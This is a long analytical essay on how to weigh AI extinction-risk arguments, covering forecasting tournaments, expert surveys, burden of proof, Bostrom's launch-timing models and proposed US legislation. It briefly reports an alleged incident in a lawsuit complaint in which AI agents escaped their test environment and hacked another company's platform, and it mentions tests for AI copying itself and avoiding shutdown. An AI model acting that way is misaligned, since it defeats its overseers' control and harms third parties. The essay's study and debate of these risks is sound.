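In June 1945 seven leading nuclear scientists sent the US Secretary of War a warning known as the Franck Report, which Russell quotes in his 1961 book. They wrote that without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the United States first demonstrated the bomb. They thought other nations might need three or four years to catch up. Niels Bohr made similar appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt, and Russell says neither paid any attention.

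Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years later, in August 1949.

Like many warnings about AI, this one came from people who had helped build the technology. It shows that such warnings are sometimes right, but one case can't show how often. The scientists were also predicting an arms race rather than extinction, and they gave a rough date, so anyone could check within five years whether they were right.

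### Why the list of past cases misleads

Every prediction that humans would go extinct by a date that has now passed was wrong. This would be true no matter how dangerous the world had been, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction.

Suppose 1,000 planets each develop ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 20% chance of killing everyone. About 107 planets survive all ten, since 0.8¹⁰ is roughly 0.107. Historians on those planets find an unbroken record of failed extinction predictions, and so do historians on planets where the same technologies were harmless. Neither group can tell from that record which kind of planet it lives on. This problem is called survivorship bias, and it resembles the mistake in the Brookhaven argument about cosmic rays. Philosophers disagree about whether being alive to look is itself evidence that the risks were low.

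The bias is much weaker for disasters that leave survivors. Most people would have lived through Ehrlich's famines and could have confirmed them. Survivorship doesn't explain the failure of Russell's prediction either. Readers in the online discussion of his argument recognised that if he had been right, anyone still able to read his essay in 2000 would have been living under a world government or among the ruins.

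Memory also distorts the list. Once an argument has failed, people remember its conclusion and forget why it was hard to answer, so it seems foolish. A sceptic may then compare the AI risk argument with a caricature of Malthus. Defenders of the argument are selective too when they list ridiculed ideas that proved true, such as continental drift, and leave out those that proved false, such as cold fusion.

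Even an unbiased list of failures wouldn't bring the probability close to zero. According to a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace,

chance of success next time = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2)

If five predictions of technological catastrophe have all failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives the sixth a 1 in 7 chance of coming true, or about 14%. This isn't a serious estimate for AI, because the rule relies on the principle of indifference, which also caused problems for the counting argument, and because five hand-picked cases are not a proper sample. But the calculation shows that a handful of failed predictions isn't enough by itself to justify calling the chance of the next one coming true negligible.

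A reader can test any list of failed predictions by asking how it would look if the danger had been real. A list of failed extinction predictions would look the same, because no one would be left to record a correct one. The failure of famine predictions does tell us something, since survivors would have recorded any that came true.

### The tournament of 2022

Researchers can also ask people with relevant knowledge or good forecasting records to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* describes the largest forecasting tournament on existential risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded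 accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast accurately.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the median estimates for 2100, with the experts in the two AI rows being those who specialised in AI:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
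| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

Months of discussion did little to narrow the groups' disagreement about AI. One critic noticed that the participants had received a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%, which could have drawn some forecasters towards that number.

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The next table shows how probable they had considered four results that actually happened. Three are language models' scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025:

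| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

They aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, the factor is between 2 and 4.

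The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of 60, and the superforecasters by a factor of 32. Specialists may simply expect a lot from the technology they study, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

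Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the existing trend. The median of the group's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than the trend formula.

### Two camps that talked for eight weeks

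The tournament covered many subjects, so participants had limited time for AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to find out why people still disagreed. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

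The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

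Each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so lack of engagement doesn't explain the gap well. Both camps also expected powerful AI to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

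Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, so people who agree on what to test may still disagree about the risk after seeing the result.

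Much of the dispute was about which reference class to use. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both observations are true, and neither group could show that its own was the better comparison for AI.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. For a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population and very low human well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%.

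The study shows that these people didn't persuade one another, but it doesn't show that nobody could have persuaded them. The organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community, which includes many people worried about AI, recommended the concerned experts. Those experts had therefore probably passed through the kind of filter Trammell describes.

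### What experts said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun regularly surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, from May and June, of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert put this chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

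These numbers are for a catastrophe that up to 90% of people could survive, so they are not probabilities of extinction. Some panellists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one on this scale happened. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

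The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also found that both groups on the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 higher than they had nine months earlier, and that the superforecasters raised their ratings more. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so AI progress had again nearly overtaken the forecast.

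Survey results vary widely depending on who is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Among the 1,321 who answered one version of the question in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers.

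In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% for such an outcome by 2100. Before the talks at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median was in the 40% to 60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question from the 2023 survey. The paper attributes much of the difference from the AI researchers to the audience having chosen to come, along with changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

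Estimates by individuals are even less representative, because journalists repeat the striking ones. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two high figures from researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's estimate has a date, human survival to late 2029 without either measure would count against it, but if extinction occurred, nobody would be alive to confirm the prediction.

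### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of many similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from past craters and the laws of motion. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI extinction has no suitable reference class and no established theory for deriving a probability, which leaves only subjective judgement.

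Those judgements are also hard to check. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, they expect humanity to survive with 99% and 99.9% probability, so a century of survival would barely favour one forecast over the other. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use such numbers to justify costly restrictions.

Their objection also applies to reassuring numbers. If nobody can derive a probability of 50%, nobody can derive 0.1% either, and a politician who treats the risk as negligible is relying on an equally subjective judgement. The lack of an agreed reference class is also no reason to think the risk is small. Forecasters add that writing down probabilities makes disagreements easier to find, and that people who refuse to give a number still act as if they had one in mind.

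One sceptic in the eight-week debate wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. If so, governments might not need a precise estimate. But this argument works only if all the estimates are above the level that calls for action, and many of the sceptics' estimates were well below 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one should treat these figures as measurements. The two groups in that debate ended with estimates that differed by a factor of about 170, and instruments whose readings differed that much would be useless. But the figures can still be of some use in policy. The 2026 panel's answers suggest that its members consider a world of rapid AI progress about five times as dangerous as one of slow progress. That comparison can be useful even if both underlying numbers are badly off.

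### What a good record on AI can show

In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with whether they thought the long-term risk was high or low. The institute concludes that the scores so far give little basis for judging whose estimates of extinction are more credible. People who were right about how fast AI would improve often ask others to trust them about extinction too, but these results give little support for doing so.

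A correct forecast that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics is evidence that the forecaster understands what AI can do. It is much weaker evidence about which goals training gives an AI, whether people could correct those goals, or whether a superintelligence could kill everyone.

A reader who trusts the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts equally would average their figures for extinction by AI, 0.4% and 3%, to get 1.7%. Giving the experts three times as much weight because of their better record on AI would raise the average to a little over 2%. This change is small, even if we assume that skill at predicting test scores carries over completely to predicting extinction.

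A forecast about the speed of AI progress matters more when someone's estimate of the risk depends on it. Suppose someone accepts the panel's figures of a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and for simplicity ignores anything in between. If they think rapid progress has a 20% chance, their total is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the surprises of recent years raise that chance to 50%, the total becomes 6%. A sceptic who had based a low estimate on slow progress should make this kind of correction, but one who always expected fast progress and thinks AI will be controllable has much less to correct.

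Both defenders and critics of the AI risk argument can wrongly carry a forecaster's reputation from one question to another. A defender may dismiss the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate as worthless because they were wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad, while a critic may accept it as about right because they have excellent records on elections and wars. Readers can catch either error by asking which premise of the argument those earlier forecasts tested.

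More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. The institute plans to check then whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from everyone else.

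## Decide who must prove what, and what to do while it is uncertain

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before forecasters agree on the size of the risk. Discussions of what they should do often turn into disputes about who has to prove what. Sceptics say nobody has shown that AI will be deadly, defenders of the AI risk argument say nobody has shown that it will be safe, and each side thinks the other has failed to prove its case.

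### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance treats a lack of proof that something is false as proof that it is true, or the reverse. Debates about AI contain two versions:

- Nobody has shown that superintelligence will be safe, so it will be deadly.
- Nobody has shown that superintelligence will be deadly, so it will be safe.

No one has yet proved or refuted the claim that superintelligence would be deadly. If the lack of a refutation made the claim true and the lack of a proof made it false, superintelligence would be both deadly and safe. The lack of a proof or refutation is good evidence only if someone would probably have found one by now.

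Scott Alexander calls the reassuring version the safe uncertainty fallacy. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he defines it as concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that extinction by AI is a "distant possibility" like every other future, and that we should "take the plunge". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, but it would be strange to conclude that it was harmless.

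Alexander considers three better arguments that Cowen might mean and rejects each. The first is that things hardly ever kill humanity. But the rate depends on which cases are counted. It is near 0% for the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture, and near 100% for the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, anyone could make the starship safer by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as uranium for their reactor. The third is that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls people saying there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between humans, when nobody had evidence that it couldn't.

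Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is no better, though. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% chance. This has the same problem as the principle of indifference, since a person who knows nothing about bloxors can't give 50% each to their being entirely red, entirely blue and entirely green. Ignorance alone doesn't justify 50% any more than it justifies zero. Alexander didn't apply this rule to AI, but based his estimate on a lot of thought about it.

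Cowen has a better point when he says that destruction is easier to describe than a coherent future, so people who keep arguing about AI tend to become more pessimistic. If that is true, their confidence is somewhat less justified, but it gives no reason to expect safety.

The alarming version is harder to find in pure form, because Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for expecting harmful goals. It tends to appear when a defender points out that a proposed safety method might fail and then treats catastrophe as established. Readers can detect either version by swapping "safe" and "deadly" in the argument and asking whether they would still accept it.

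### Three rules for the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution does. The debate about AI has no judge, so people choose a rule for themselves, usually without saying so. The burden could lie with whoever makes the surprising claim, whoever makes the confident claim, or whoever imposes the risk. Each rule treats people who put the risk at 99%, 5% and zero differently:

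| Who has the burden? | Says 99% | Says 5% | Says zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever makes the surprising claim | Nearly all of it, if extinction would be the surprise | A little | None |
| Whoever makes the confident claim | A lot | A little | The most |
| Whoever imposes the risk | None for warning, some for demanding a ban | A lot if they build AI | A lot if they build AI, none if they only watch |

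The rule about surprising claims gives different results depending on who applies it, because people are surprised by different things. An estimate of 99% will astonish someone who regards AI as one more invention, while an estimate of zero will astonish someone who regards it as a more intelligent successor to humans. For the second person, the top row of the table is reversed. Applying the rule therefore mostly repeats the dispute about which past cases to compare AI with.

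Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a confident claim needs. To move from a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, to 99%, a person needs evidence that is 891 times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. To come down to 5%, they need evidence only about twice as probable if AI is safe. People who say zero usually mean something like one in a million, but even that requires evidence about 111,000 times as probable if AI is safe. Someone who says 5% still has to explain why the figure isn't 0.05%, but has much less to justify than someone who says 99% or zero.

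Who has to justify a risk depends more on what people do than on what they believe. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it, even if no patient has shown that it is poisonous. By the same rule, AI developers should have to justify exposing everyone else to their product, whether they put the risk at 5% or at zero. A retired engineer who puts the risk at zero but builds nothing has no such duty.

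But stopping AI would impose a risk too, because some patients would die waiting for treatments that AI could have found. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, though Amodei still argues for slower progress. So Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, should explain what harm the ban would do.

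People go wrong when they change the burden of proof to suit themselves. A company asked to show that its model is safe may answer that human extinction is an extraordinary claim and requires extraordinary evidence. That might be a fair reply to someone who puts the probability of extinction at 99%, but it doesn't answer a neighbour who puts it at 5% and asks what gives the company the right to take that chance.

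### What to believe and what to do

A juror who thinks there is an 80% chance that the defendant is guilty should vote to acquit, because a criminal conviction requires more certainty than that. That standard is high because a wrongful conviction harms an innocent person. Hiring a babysitter involves different stakes, so the juror can keep the 80% estimate and refuse to hire the defendant as one.

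With AI too, how likely we think a catastrophe is should depend only on the evidence, but what we should do also depends on how bad each mistake would be. "Nobody has shown that it is safe, so we shouldn't build it yet" is not an argument from ignorance, because its conclusion isn't that the AI would be deadly. Whether it is good advice depends on what we would lose by waiting. A person can also think catastrophe very unlikely and still want companies to test for it.

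Both sides mix up these standards. Some defenders seem to raise their estimate of the risk because so much is at stake, and some sceptics seem to lower theirs because the proposed remedies are expensive. It helps to ask whether a person's estimate would change if the remedy were free, because if it would, the original estimate reflected more than the risk.

### When a year's delay is worth it

A simple calculation shows how the costs determine the standard for action. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year costs 2 million lives because cures arrive later, that it reduces the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that 8.2 billion people are alive. If the risk without the delay is p, the delay saves an average of 0.1 × p × 8.2 billion lives. It is worth its cost if

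0.1 × p × 8,200,000,000 > 2,000,000

which is true when p is above about 0.24%. At a risk of 5%, the delay saves an average of 41 million lives for the 2 million it costs.

All of these figures are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. The general formula is

p > (lives lost to delay ÷ lives at stake + risk added by delay) ÷ share of the risk removed

Waiting could increase the risk, for example if less careful developers used the time to overtake more careful ones, or if countries went to war over the ban. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption in turn.

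| Change to the example | Delay pays above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24% |
| Delay removes a hundredth of the risk, not a tenth | 2.4% |
| 100 billion future people count as well | 0.018% |
| Delay adds 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk | 1.2% |
| 100 billion future people count, and delay adds 0.1 points | 1.0% |

The last row matters for people who care a great deal about future generations. If waiting is safe, counting 100 billion future people lowers the threshold to about one in 5,400. But if waiting adds even a small risk of extinction, those people are at risk whether we wait or not, and the threshold stays at about one in 100 however many of them there are.

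The 2022 tournament's median estimates of the risk of extinction by AI were 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. In the original example, either estimate justifies a delay. If a delay removes just a hundredth of the risk, only the experts' estimate justifies it. People who argue about whether the risk is 0.4% or 3% may therefore get further by discussing what researchers would do with an extra year.

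A calculation that favours one year of delay may also favour another. If each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, someone who puts the initial risk at 5% should wait 29 years, until it falls below 0.24%, while someone who puts it at 0.4% should wait five. Safety research probably wouldn't continue at a steady pace for 29 years, so anyone proposing a long delay needs to explain how the later years would reduce the risk.

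### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom did a great deal to spread the fear of superintelligence, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues against delaying it for long. He points out that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, mostly of disease and old age. He rejects the comparison of building it to Russian roulette and prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation on a heart patient, who may die on the table but will certainly die without treatment.

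His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a risk x of killing everyone increases their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Even MIRI's research leaders, who put the risk above 90%, might accept that gamble if they cared only about the life expectancy of people now alive. The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

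The 97% and the 0.24% answer different questions, since hardly anyone has to choose between now and never. Bostrom also considers when to launch. He assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so a year's wait reduces anyone's chance of living to see it by 2.5%. If the wait also removes a tenth of the risk, it pays when

0.975 × (1 − 0.9p) > 1 − p

or when p is above about 20%. But one in 40 is too high for a short delay. Bostrom himself says that about 170,000 people die every day, which makes 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. With that death rate, the threshold is about 7%. This is still far above 0.24%, mainly because the earlier example supposed that a year's delay would cost 2 million lives, and Bostrom's model treats everyone who dies during the wait as someone whom superintelligence would have saved.

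The best waiting time in Bostrom's models is usually less than ten years, except when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The longest waits occur when research moves at a moderate speed, because a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he often favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before putting it to wide use.

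Bostrom also models a decision-maker who keeps testing the system and launches it only when the results are good enough. In this model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. If the risk stayed the same, a system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Such tests would expose a very dangerous system but would do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Bostrom concludes that the best plan is a policy that responds to evidence, rather than a fixed launch date. He adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

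The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but eight billion people can't each refuse the launch of a superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. He also grants that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. When he allows for this reluctance, using a figure from health economics, the limit in the now-or-never model falls only from 97% to about 93%. Someone who would refuse a 90% chance of immediate death for any number of extra years has good reason to think the model misses something about what people want.

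In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive, and a note on the online version warns that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. The obvious one is future generations. Counting them would favour patience, because a long delay would do them little harm, while extinction would mean they never live. Better medicine without superintelligence would also favour patience. In one of Bostrom's examples, if other research were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten does now.

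### Pascal's mugging

Sceptics sometimes complain that such calculations let a tiny probability of a vast loss dominate every choice. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God worthwhile. In Bostrom's later story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in a quadrillion, but the mugger keeps increasing the reward until handing over the wallet looks like a good deal.

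The comparison to a mugging doesn't fit a risk of 5%, or even 0.24%. About one American home in 400 (0.25%) has a fire in a given year, and insuring against that is widely seen as reasonable. People who put the risk from AI at such levels can defend a delay by counting only those now alive.

At a risk of one in a million, the year's delay in the example would save an average of 820 lives and lose 2 million. It would save more lives than it lost only if about 20 trillion future people were counted. At a risk of one in a billion, that number would be 20 quadrillion. As in the mugging, the case for delay would then depend almost entirely on how large a future the speaker imagines, and no available evidence could distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. But a test that cost a few million dollars and removed a tenth of a one-in-a-million risk might be well worth buying, because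 it would save an average of 820 lives.

A decision should depend on how much an action changes the risk. Even if the risk is 5%, one donor might lower it by only one in a billion. That would still save eight lives on average. Acting on such small odds can sound like Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a huge payoff is used to justify a demand, but people also vote with only a tiny chance of deciding the election. The donor's main difficulty is knowing whether the donation would lower the risk by one in a billion or one in a trillion, or would do harm.

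Optimists can commit the same error. Under Bostrom's simple formula, a 99.997% risk of killing everyone would be acceptable if people could live for 1.4 million years after a successful launch instead of 1,400. A mugger could promise longer lives as easily as a larger reward. An argument is suspect if the speaker can make it more convincing by enlarging the prize or the disaster, without any new evidence that it will happen.

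### Where institutions put the burden

The simplest way to find out where a law or policy puts the burden of proof is to ask what happens if nobody can tell whether an AI is safe.

In the Future of Life Institute's public statement of October 2025, signatories including Hinton and Bengio called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. They put the burden of proof on whoever would impose the risk, without claiming that superintelligence will be deadly. But their standard is very hard to meet, because AI researchers have disagreed about the danger for decades, and a minority of doubters could keep the ban in place even if the majority were right that development would be safe. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much would be lost by waiting and how large the risk is. Someone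 who puts the risk at 5% can accept a much longer ban than someone who puts it at 0.1%.

In Congress, three bills on the most advanced AI were under discussion in early December 2026, and none was law. All of them would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but they differ in what they ask of developers:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the developer can't satisfy the regulator, the model stays unreleased.
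- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with supporters in both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies and make models meet federal safety standards. It would also let the government limit how fast abilities grow.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check models and would set no binding federal safety standards. With no standard for a model to fail, officials who want to block it would probably have to make the case that it is dangerous.

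A single bill can divide the burden of proof. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That puts the burden on developers. In the same announcement, Jacobs described an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the government would presumably have to show that they do. Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three. They think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the emergency power would begin almost at once.

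A court normally puts the burden of proof on whoever sues. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to halt further development of the most advanced models by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, as ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. They rely on California's law against unfair competition, so they don't have to prove that extinction is probable, but they must show that the companies are breaking that law, and development continues if the evidence is inconclusive.

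The groups try to meet this burden partly by citing the companies' own conduct. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by alleging that hundreds of AI agents escaped from their test environment at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the groups also quote warnings by the companies' executives, and noted that no court had yet ruled on the claims. An executive's warning makes it harder for a company to call the danger imaginary, but it is weaker evidence of how large the danger is, since executives have no better way of calculating that than anyone else.

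Anthropic has put some of the burden on itself. In November it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, because it wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment first. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. This is how the rule about imposing risks should work, except that the company that wants to train the model also sets the standard and decides when it has met it.

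Amodei's general position puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and says he believes people can build AI safely, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So if the evidence is inconclusive, Anthropic continues, though more slowly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the essay frustrating because Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

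Other critics object to who is deciding. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei wants laws that require testing, outside evaluators and limits on speed. But a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now.

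A delay by one company also changes less than the calculation for a worldwide delay suggests. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if the others carry on, superintelligence may arrive at almost the same time. Few patients would lose a cure, and safety researchers would gain little time. The delay could still reduce the risk if the company used it to improve security, which would make it harder for someone less careful to steal the model.
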